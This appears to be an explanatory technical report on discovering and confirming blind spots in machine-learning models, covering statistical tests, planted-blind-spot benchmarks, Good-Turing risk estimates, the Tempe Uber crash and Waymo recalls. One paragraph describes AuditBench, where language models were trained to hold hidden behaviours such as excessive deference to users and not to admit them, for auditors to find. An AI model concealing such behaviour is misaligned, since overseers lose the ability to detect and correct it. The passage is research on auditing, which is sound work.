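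For a model with edited stored facts, about 41 of 135 proposed differences on one set of prompts remained statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Their average AUC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter, so a test for a blind spot also needs a minimum gap.

### A procedure for confirming a weakness

For the white dogs, a reasonable check would go as follows:

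1. Write the hypothesis so that another person could sort new photographs by it, for example "the classifier calls more dogs cats when most of the coat is white".
2. Collect new photographs that fit, along with near misses, such as black and brown dogs of similar breeds in similar places. Use the same source for both sets, and choose the photographs without seeing the classifier's answers.
3. Decide on the smallest gap worth acting on and the number of photographs.
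4. Run the classifier and test whether the error rates differ, for instance with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.
5. Correct for every hypothesis tested.
6. Report the gap with a confidence interval, whether or not it reached the minimum.

Near misses help separate coat colour from other explanations. If many of the failures had snow in the background, the team should include black dogs in snow. If the classifier fails on those just as often, the problem is probably the snow. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a hypothesis, since most existing tools retrieve examples that resemble the evidence for it.

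For step 3, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of photographs:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ) / π + p(1 − p) / (1 − π)]

Here p is the error rate on other dogs, δ is the true gap, c is the minimum gap, and π is the share of the photographs that show white dogs. For an 80% chance that the observed gap reaches the minimum, z is 0.84. Suppose p is 10%, the true gap is 20 points and the minimum is 10 points. If half of the photographs show white dogs, the team needs about 43 photographs in total. If it draws dogs at random and 2% are white, it needs about 750. These sample sizes do not guarantee a significant result, so a careful team would collect more.

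Suppose the team collects 100 photographs of each kind, and the classifier misclassifies 42 of the white dogs and 12 of the others. The gap in error rates is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18 to 42 and a p-value below 0.0001. If this was one of twelve hypotheses, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would require a p-value of about 0.0042 or less even if no other hypothesis passed, so this result qualifies. The interval can be corrected simply by dividing the 5% error allowance by twelve, which widens it to 13 to 47 points. The whole interval is still above the 10-point minimum, so the team can treat white dogs as a confirmed weakness.

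With only 25 photographs of each kind, 8 errors against 5 would give a gap of 12 points, with an uncorrected interval from about −12 to 36. The observed gap exceeds the minimum, but the classifier could be no worse on white dogs, or much worse. The team would need more photographs before reporting the weakness or dropping it.

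## Measuring what a discovery method misses

After confirming the problem with white dogs, the team will want to know how many other blind spots its classifier has. The natural measure of a search is its recall, the share of the model's blind spots that it found. Computing recall requires a complete list of blind spots, and nobody has one for a real model. Just 20 yes-or-no properties give about 3.5 billion combinations to check, and a blind spot may depend on a property that isn't among the 20.

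Researchers can estimate how much a discovery method misses by planting blind spots in a model and counting how many the method finds. They can also use the failures in a random sample to estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up.

### Planting blind spots in real data

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases to compare Domino with earlier methods. Each case has a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one known slice on which the model's accuracy is at least ten points lower. The researchers created the slices from categories and attributes that the datasets already recorded.

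| Cause of the errors | How the researchers created it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | Cut a subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class | 202 |
| Misleading correlation | Select examples so that the label and another attribute have a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Wrong labels | Corrupt 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass | 327 |

Photographs account for 984 of the cases, chest X-rays for 221 and recordings of brain activity for 30.

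Researchers can score a method by matching each known slice with the discovered group that fits it best and calculating precision-at-10, the fraction of the group's top ten examples that belong to the slice. This suits a person who will look at only a few examples, but it doesn't measure how much of the slice the method found. A group with eight correct images in its top ten scores 0.8 whether the slice contains 10 images or 500.

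Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and missed about 790. That total depends on the mix of cases, more than half of which involve a misleading correlation. In those cases, simply sorting photographs by label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering.

### Planting blind spots in drawn images

A model trained on real data may also have natural blind spots, so Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark of drawn shapes in which networks detect squares. They trained 100 networks on images that varied in six to eight properties. Each network had one to three blind spots, each defined by a combination of five to seven properties. The networks were right on about 99% of images outside the blind spots and almost none inside, so there were few errors left that could form other blind spots.

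Each method could return up to ten groups. A group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its images come from it. The method has found the blind spot if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. This gives two measures:

discovery rate = blind spots found / blind spots planted

false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no blind spot / groups returned

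Suppose a planted blind spot contains 100 white dogs. A method returns one group of 50 images with 45 of these dogs and another group of 50 with 40 different ones. Both groups belong to the blind spot, and together they cover 85 of the 100 dogs, so the method has found the blind spot. A single group of 200 images that included all 100 dogs would not count, because only half of its images are white dogs.

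Plumb and colleagues then planted blind spots in networks trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For one network that had to detect animals, they mislabelled the training photographs that showed zebras and those that showed elephants with people. They also lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%, which makes it easier for a method to score. The table includes Barlow, a 2021 method that fits a decision tree to features from a separate network.

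| Method | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even the best method missed about half of the blind spots planted in the COCO networks. Part of the drop in performance may come from natural blind spots, which can take up some of the ten groups that a method returns. Real photographs also vary in far more ways than drawn shapes. The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude the networks on which a method found nothing.

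### Why several narrow blind spots are harder to find

On the drawn shapes, every method's discovery rate fell as the number of blind spots in a network rose from one to three. Much of the drop comes from methods merging separate blind spots. If a method puts two blind spots of 50 images each into one group of 100, each makes up only half of the group. That is below the 80% threshold, so neither counts as found, even though every image in the group is a real failure.

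Narrow blind spots are harder to find because each extra property that defines one leaves fewer images in it, and clustering easily misses small groups. On the drawn shapes, every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrower blind spots, and on COCO all four methods found fewer of them.

These two effects were hard to separate in the COCO networks. When Plumb and colleagues tried to plant more blind spots, the networks were less likely to learn the narrow ones. Narrow blind spots made up 54% of those learned in networks with one planted blind spot, but 40% in networks with three. The researchers therefore trained further networks in which only one factor varied, and both effects remained. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on networks with one broad blind spot, while PlaneSpot did better on networks with several. A benchmark that plants one blind spot per model can therefore favour the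 wrong method for a model that has many.

### Benchmark results since 2022

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested their influence embeddings on a version of SpotCheck with fewer properties. The method found slightly more blind spots than PlaneSpot (a discovery rate of 0.91 against 0.85), but its share of false groups was about twice as high (a false discovery rate of 0.15 against 0.07).

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same dataset. On the bird photographs in which the background misleads the classifier, Domino's precision-at-10 was 1.00 in *GH-ESD* but 0.53 in *CB-SLICE* for an ordinary network. The choice of images to search may explain much of the difference. In the dataset's official validation images, the link between bird and background does not hold, so waterbirds on land are common. *CB-SLICE* took its validation images from the training data, where waterbirds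 on land are rare. A user with a real model usually faces this harder search, since a blind spot often exists because the inputs in it are rare.

*CB-SLICE* also measured how much of the whole discovered group belonged to the known slice. For Domino on that ordinary network, only 5% of the group did, compared with about half of its ten strongest members. Someone who looked at only those ten photographs would greatly overestimate how well the group matched the slice.

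*GH-ESD* introduced a benchmark of failures that occurred naturally rather than being planted. The researchers ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 photographs. Three experts studied the errors and defined 42 patterns, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to these patterns.

On the detection patterns, the paper's method had a recall of 0.90 with 102 hypotheses. HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, had a recall of 0.71 with 3,666 combinations. Both figures rely on a language model to judge whether a hypothesis was related to a pattern, and a stricter rule would lower them.

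This measures recall against the experts' list, which may be far from complete. The researchers replaced all predictions outside the 42 patterns with the correct answers, which removed any blind spot the experts had overlooked from the benchmark. The list may also favour failures that people expect. Hypotheses that a language model wrote from general knowledge scored 0.62 on precision-at-10, while those drawn from the images scored 0.21.

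### Whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots planted by training on wrong labels differ from natural ones. The planted ones are probably easier to find, because the networks failed on nearly every image inside them, whereas a natural weakness may lower accuracy by only ten or twenty points. Training on wrong labels also forces a network to detect the property that defines the blind spot.

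The way researchers plant a weakness in a language model can change how easily others find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and not to admit it. Auditors had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. These behaviours are habits rather than confident errors, but results on a benchmark of planted errors could also depend on how the errors were planted.

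Planting a blind spot can also fail. Of the 90 COCO networks in Plumb and colleagues' main set, only 65 learned every blind spot intended for them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models. Seven passed, meaning that each showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If a search finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model barely shows the behaviour.

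A more basic limit is that researchers can plant only properties they have thought of, and usually only those a dataset records. A high discovery rate therefore shows that a method can recover a listed property without seeing the list. It is weaker evidence that the method would find a property nobody could have planted.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

The team can learn something about its own classifier without planting anything. Suppose it runs the classifier on random photographs from its users until it has 500 failures, and someone sorts these into types. Fifteen of the types contain exactly one failure. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

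chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once / failures = 15 / 500 = 3%.

We can see why by removing each of the 500 failures in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 499. For 15 of them, it doesn't. So a failure added to 499 others would be of a new type about 3% of the time, and the rate is almost the same for a failure added to all 500.

If the classifier fails on 5% of photographs, then about 0.15% of photographs will produce a new type of failure. The estimate does not give the number of missing types, since the 3% of failures that are new could belong to one fairly common type or to hundreds of very rare ones. It also does not measure how much harm they would do.

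The estimate is also uncertain. If ten other types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 5.3%. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a search that stops on this estimate alone may stop too early when the sample is small.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) show how large that risk is in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, where they simulated random encounters with 20 equally common software bugs. The estimate was slightly too high on average, which is what they mean by "upper bound". But with 25 encounters, it was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples.

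With 100 encounters, the share of samples in which the estimate was not too low rose to 89%, but all 20 bugs had already appeared in about 89% of the samples. So when some bugs had not yet appeared, the estimate was nearly always too low. A release decision needs a proper confidence bound as well as the estimate.

### When a slice shows no failures

The team may also want to clear a particular slice, such as cats photographed indoors. Suppose it tests 300 independent photographs from the slice and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

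p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%.

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about 3/n for n draws without a failure.

The draws must be independent and represent the slice as it occurs in use. If the 300 photographs are frames from ten videos, and frames from the same video nearly always succeed or fail together, the team has only about ten independent draws and a bound of 26%. The labels must also be correct, and the team must choose the slice before seeing the results. If it tests 100 slices with 300 photographs each and finds no failures, it must raise each bound to about 2.5% to be 95% confident that all 100 hold.

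The bound applies to the average failure rate over the slice, so it can miss a narrower blind spot within it. Suppose one indoor cat in 200 wears a knitted coat, and the classifier fails on all of them. The failure rate for indoor cats is then 0.5%, well within the bound, and 300 random photographs have a 22% chance of including no cat in a coat.

### What counts as a draw and as a type

Both calculations cover only inputs that the sampling can produce. If the company's photographs come from a region with no hairless cats, neither the 3% nor the 1% includes them, however large the sample. The failures must also come from random sampling, because a search that keeps looking near errors it has already found will collect many failures of the same types. That lowers the share of types seen once and makes the remaining risk look smaller.

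The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts the failures. If the team sorts its 500 failures only into "dogs called cats" and "cats called dogs", no type occurs just once, so the estimate is zero. If it treats every photograph as its own type, the estimate is 100%. If white dogs and wet dogs are in the same group, they count as one type, so when the team has found only one of them, the estimate doesn't count the other as missing.

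*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates how many ideas in a set of texts remain unseen. It groups the texts by shared words, which leaves paraphrases in separate groups and raises the number of groups seen once. The paper therefore treats the result as an upper bound on novelty. Failure counts can be inflated in the same way. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, fixing one error slice also improved accuracy on slices that shared one of its tags, so slices with different descriptions may have a common cause.

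### Species estimation in software and AI testing

Biologists use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many automatically generated inputs. When no error has appeared after n inputs, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. The bound applies only to errors within the fuzzer's search space.

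Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a bug's frequency in fuzzing reflects the input generator rather than the users. They instead propose sampling from people who use a test version. The data must record every encounter with a bug, because public bug lists often contain only one report per bug, however many people encountered it. If 500 reports describe 500 different bugs, the estimate is 100%, even if most users keep encountering the same three.

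*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* deals with a developer who checks the results after every test and stops once the risk looks low. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks.

It works like the gambler's bets behind e-values. The gambler bets against the claim that the chance of a new type of failure is at least u. After each test, the stake is multiplied by

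1 + λ × (u − new),

where new is 1 if the test produced a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With u at 1% and λ at 1, about 300 tests without a new type turn $1 into $20, which is enough to reject the claim at 95% confidence. This matches the rule of three. The full method spreads the money over many values of λ and many starting times. The later starts matter because new types are common early in testing and would otherwise ruin the gambler before the risk falls.

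On records of real sessions with coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound calculated for a single check. The method still needs tests that represent actual use, but it can correct for a known difference between the tests and actual use. The developer must also decide what counts as a new type of failure. One sensible option in the paper is to count a failure as new if no fix made so far would prevent it.

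In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) count conditions of use rather than failures, estimating how much of a system's use falls in conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. For recordings from wearable sensors, they first treated 14 activities as the conditions. Dividing these by tilt and intensity of movement gave 78 conditions and a higher estimate. With still finer divisions, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples.

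This figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the data, and a model doesn't necessarily fail in a condition with few examples. They also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to conditions that never appeared. The total therefore omits the conditions that matter most for unknown failures.

Software engineers have also borrowed capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose PlaneSpot leads the team to 20 confirmed weaknesses, and a person searching by hand finds 15, including 10 of PlaneSpot's 20. If the hand search also found half of all weaknesses, there are 30 in total, and the team has found 25 of them. The calculation assumes that a weakness found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, some weaknesses are easier to find by either search, so the true total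 is probably higher.

### What an empty search shows

The value of a search that finds nothing depends on its discovery rate. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that its classifier has a blind spot for cats in poor light. It runs a method that would find such a blind spot 48% of the time, which was PlaneSpot's rate on COCO, and that never returns a false group. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the blind spot exists is

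(0.5 × 0.52) / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5) = 34%.

The chance would fall to 11% at PlaneSpot's rate on drawn shapes (0.88), but would still be 46% at Spotlight's rate on COCO (0.14). Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running standard tests on representative data with accurate labels.

The discovery rate for hairless cats is zero because none of the photographs show one. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't change the probability that the model has this blind spot.

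## Finding unlisted hazards in driving and robotic systems

The classifier in the earlier sections gives one answer per photograph, and each answer is right or wrong on its own. A driverless car or robot produces many answers a second and acts on them together. Some errors do no harm because the next answer corrects them, but others last long enough to cause a collision. Engineers therefore have to look for blind spots in the whole system, from the sensors to the brakes.

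### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers dangers caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. As examples of functional insufficiencies, a specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake. The circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour is called the triggering condition.

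The standard sorts driving scenarios into four categories, based on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *What are the key considerations for SOTIF-related software development?*, a guide from the engineering company LHP, describes these categories. The examples here are made up.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | In tests, the car stops for people at crossings. | In tests, the car brakes too late for cyclists at night. |
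| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested a person carrying a ladder, but the car would stop. | Nobody has tested a person pushing a bicycle, and the car would not stop. |

An unknown hazardous scenario often involves an unlisted factor, but it can also be an untested combination of listed ones.

Under the standard, developers test the sensing, the planning and the complete system in known scenarios. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they evaluate the remaining risk. They first choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, and then a validation target for showing that they have met it, such as a long test drive without hazardous behaviour. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 hours without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. A successful drive puts an upper bound on the total risk but doesn't show which scenarios are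 dangerous. The 2022 edition also added a part on monitoring vehicles after release.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The car had logged no sensor or system failure, and its radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

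The software predicted an object's path using its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. It usually expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. An unknown object, which the software classed as "other", had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no goal either. The software could still predict from the person's movement that they would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

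Whenever the class changed, the software also stopped using the object's past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
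| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 3.9 seconds the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact. It was traveling at 44.8 mph and could have stopped in about 140 feet without exceeding the software's limits for normal braking, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

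The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because the company was worried about false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the software was not programmed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The human operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit the woman.

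Uber's engineers had considered people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, since the software could predict such a path. They hadn't accounted for an object's class changing partway through an encounter, which the bicycle probably made more likely. Testing the classifier on separate images could have revealed the misclassifications, but not the loss of the object's past positions. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

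### From missed frames to a missed person

Suppose a detector misses people pushing bicycles in 30% of video frames, and the car brakes too late if the detector misses five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five given frames is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If the detector instead misses some people for the whole encounter and never misses the others, the chance is 30%. Both detectors have the same error rate per frame, but the second is about 120 times as likely to miss all five.

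Most detectors will be somewhere in between. If r is the chance of a miss right after another miss, and earlier frames make no further difference, then

chance of five misses in a row = 0.3 × r⁴.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (r) | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (independent) | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 (whole encounter) | 30% |

Systematic errors tend to fall near the bottom of the table because their cause stays in view. The person holds the bicycle in every frame, whereas random sensor noise changes from one frame to the next. Engineers can estimate r from labelled video, but not from unrelated photographs, by counting how often a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next.

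Independent misses can also be harmful, because a long encounter gives many chances for several to occur in a row. In a five-second encounter at ten frames a second, the chance of at least one run of five misses is about 8%.

The effect of an error also depends on the rest of the software. A program that stores each object for half a second can bridge a few missed frames, but it can't make up for a detector that misses a person in every frame. In Tempe, even brief changes in the woman's classification did harm, because each one erased her tracking history. Engineers therefore have to replay realistic sequences of errors through the complete system to learn which ones are dangerous.

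### Finding blind spots in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A false positive is a box with no matching object, and a false negative is an object the detector missed. A detector may find three cars in a street photograph and miss a fourth, so an embedding of the whole photograph is a poor guide to why it missed that car. Newer discovery methods therefore examine individual objects.

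Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, cluster each error together with its surroundings:

1. Crop the object and a region twice its size, compute an embedding of each crop, and join the two.
2. Compress the result to ten numbers and look for dense groups of errors, leaving isolated errors out.
3. Add the correct detections that lie close to each group. Then compute the group's precision, the share of boxes that are right, and its recall, the share of real objects that the detector found.
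4. Have a vision-language model answer questions about each error, such as what blocks the view. A language model asks follow-up questions and summarises the answers for the whole group.

They tested this on detectors with a 2015 design, using GPT-3.5 as the language model. For a car detector, VISLIX returned 13 groups. One contained airport scenes, another showed cars with open bonnets, and a third included motorcycles, with only 12% of its boxes correct. ConceptSlicer, an earlier tool that relies on predefined visual concepts, found three distinct groups on the same detector, all of which VISLIX also found. ConceptSlicer missed the open bonnets because its predefined concepts didn't include them.

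Six engineers and researchers with experience in driving systems tried the tool. One noticed snow in a few pictures and searched the errors for cars in snow. The resulting group had 5 false positives and 8 false negatives, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. Those figures imply three correct detections. The program had added these because they were close to the errors in the embedding, not because they showed snow, so it may have left out other cars in snow that the detector found. Snow is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would take new photographs. Another expert spotted a dense group of people with horses on the map of errors, which the clustering had missed.

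The researchers then trained a person detector further on images similar to eight of the groups. Its mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall, rose from 75.4% to 78.8%, while the same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. They measured precision on the same images they had used to find the groups, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

The written explanations were less reliable. For one group of errors by a dog detector, the language model's explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog, or the bounding box had covered only part of it. Collecting pictures of towels without dogs would not fix either problem.

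*GH-ESD* starts with hypotheses in words. A language model lists reasons why a detector might fail, and adds others from captions of objects in the data. A vision-language model then receives each hypothesis with the coordinates of one object and has to answer yes or no. The method turns the model's internal scores for the two words into a match between 0 and 1:

match = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

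A yes score of 2 and a no score of 0 give a match of 0.88. The method then tests whether errors become more common as the match increases.

On GESD, the benchmark of expert-defined failure patterns that came with the method, the method's precision-at-10 for detectors was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. The method did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false positives (0.64). Giving the model a specific object's coordinates helped. For faces partly hidden by objects, precision-at-10 was 0.80 with coordinates and 0.60 with whole images. Scores for individual patterns ranged from 1.0 for rubbish skips that detectors mistook for trucks to 0.2 for pushchairs that they mistook for bicycles.

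Full sentences can also express relations that separate tags lose. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify what hides the bicycle, but the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person" does. That hypothesis matched an expert-defined pattern of 335 bicycles seen from the front or back while people rode or pushed them. Giving such images extra weight in further training raised a detector's mean average precision on bicycles from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary further training on all bicycle photographs. But the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference.

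### Discoveries on public roads

Some hazards are discovered only after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has recalled its software several times since 2025 because of how its cars behaved on public roads. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company explained that its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses, then driven past while the buses were still stopped with their red lights flashing.

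Waymo's software already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The engineers had plainly considered school buses, since the software had rules for them, but the new prediction method interacted with the old feature in a way that caused the failure.

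On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such cases. Media reports had meanwhile prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open its own investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, but no collisions. It finished updating the affected cars on 17 November.

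The problem continued after the update, and the NTSB is investigating further cases in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the update. This suggests that the interaction Waymo found was not the only cause. It doesn't show that the rate stayed the same, because the period after the update was much longer and people may have been watching more closely.

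A second case involved freeway construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day and all seven Bay Area cases on another. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, so errors can be correlated across a whole fleet.

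Waymo updated the software in June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, three of them a few days after another update. The company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the other recall was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

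A single event can reveal an unlisted hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that an empty car had detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and driven on. Because the detector had worked, a search for detection errors would have missed this failure. That same day, Waymo restricted driving where and when such floods were more likely.

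These cases show how hazards that escaped testing became visible, but not how well Waymo's testing works overall, because recalls leave out the hazards that testing caught before release. People could notice the rise in school-bus incidents because someone was already counting them, which isn't possible for kinds of events that no one has thought of.

Driving logs can help find unlisted hazards because later frames show what an object did. If the software predicts that a person will stay still and the log shows her in the next lane two seconds later, a program can flag the prediction without a human label. It can also flag objects that the software repeatedly reclassifies, for example from vehicle to bicycle, since real objects do not change in this way. Engineers could then cluster the flagged objects with their surroundings, as VISLIX does. In the Tempe log, both checks would have flagged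 the woman before the impact. Neither check would flag a person whom the sensors never detected, or one whom the software consistently classified as a cyclist and whose movement matched its prediction.

Ranking the flagged clips matters because a fleet produces far more data than people can watch. For example, 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day record 30,000 hours daily. If one hour in a thousand contains a flagged object, reviewers get at least 30 new clips a day.

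### Turning a factor into a test parameter

Once engineers have confirmed a new factor, they have to define it precisely enough that two people would label the same clip the same way. "Unusual pedestrian" would be too vague to test. They can then add the factor to the scenario parameterization, the list of quantities that their simulated tests vary. The Tempe crash suggests at least two parameters: what the person is pushing or carrying, and how far they are from the nearest crossing.

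The range should include the conditions of the original failure and extend well beyond them. The nearest crossing in Tempe was 380 feet away, so a test that varied the distance from 0 to 100 feet would have left out the conditions of the crash. For the first parameter, the pedestrian might be pushing nothing, a bicycle, a pushchair or a shopping trolley. Testing several objects shows whether the problem is the bicycle itself or anything with wheels.

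The simulator also has to reproduce whatever causes the failure. Engineers can check this by recreating real clips in the simulator and running the same detector on both. If the detector misses the bicycle in 30% of the real frames but only 3% of the simulated ones, the simulated bicycle probably lacks a detail that affects detection, such as thin spokes or reflections. The errors should also last about as long in both, because a simulator with the right miss rate but misses that are independent from frame to frame would make the car look much safer than it is.

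To estimate the factor's frequency, engineers again need a random sample, here of ordinary driving, because accident records can mislead. The stretch of road in Tempe had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, yet the city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day after the crash. (The NTSB noted that a musical event had probably raised the number.)

Interpreting the results requires knowing how often each case occurs in real use, since tests deliberately include many rare cases. Suppose half of the simulated pedestrians push bicycles, and the car hits 8% of those and none of the others, for an average of 4% over all runs. If only 1% of people crossing real roads push a bicycle, the estimated rate in use is 0.08%, or one in 1,250 crossings.

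Finally, the engineers have to rerun the whole campaign. Adding a parameter with four values turns a full grid of 10,000 runs into 40,000, though testing only selected combinations takes fewer. Running just the new bicycle scenarios would be faster but could miss problems the fix creates elsewhere. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after an update that included changes to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

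## Do these methods find factors that nobody had listed?

Uber's engineers learned which factors their tests had left out only after the Tempe crash. Discovery methods would be most useful if they could find such factors earlier. Whether they do depends on what counts as new, because a factor can be missing from the records, from the engineers' thinking, or from the features a method uses.

### Four grades of finding

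Suppose the records for the cat-and-dog photographs list breed, camera and location. A discovery about the classifier then has one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | The records contain every attribute involved, but nobody had looked at them together. | The classifier fails on Samoyeds photographed with camera B. |
| Unrecorded attribute | The engineers would name the attribute if someone asked what might matter, but the records have no column for it. | The classifier fails on white dogs. |
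| Unlisted factor | The attribute is missing even from the list that the engineers would write. | The classifier fails on dogs wearing a plastic cone after surgery. |
| Inexpressible factor | The features do not encode the attribute, so no grouping based on them can separate the failures. | The classifier reacts to a faint pattern from one camera's sensor, but the embedding comes from shrunken copies in which the pattern has disappeared. |

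Slice Finder and SliceLine search tables of recorded attributes, so they can find only new combinations of those attributes. A method that works on embeddings can also find factors that nobody recorded, but it assumes that the features can characterise the errors, so it misses any factor the features can't express.

An unlisted factor can be something everyone recognises on sight, such as a plastic cone. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use "unknown" this way, to mean a concept that a researcher could not have specified beforehand but may fully understand afterwards. An unlisted factor differs from an unrecorded attribute in that the engineers would not have thought of it, so nobody can reliably grade a finding without knowing what they would have written down.

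### Drains, cages and broccoli

The collapsed-lung model is the best-known case of hidden stratification, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' term for unrecognised subgroups within a class that affect how well a model performs. The dataset's 112,120 chest X-rays have labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. To measure the difference in performance, the researchers had a radiologist label every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

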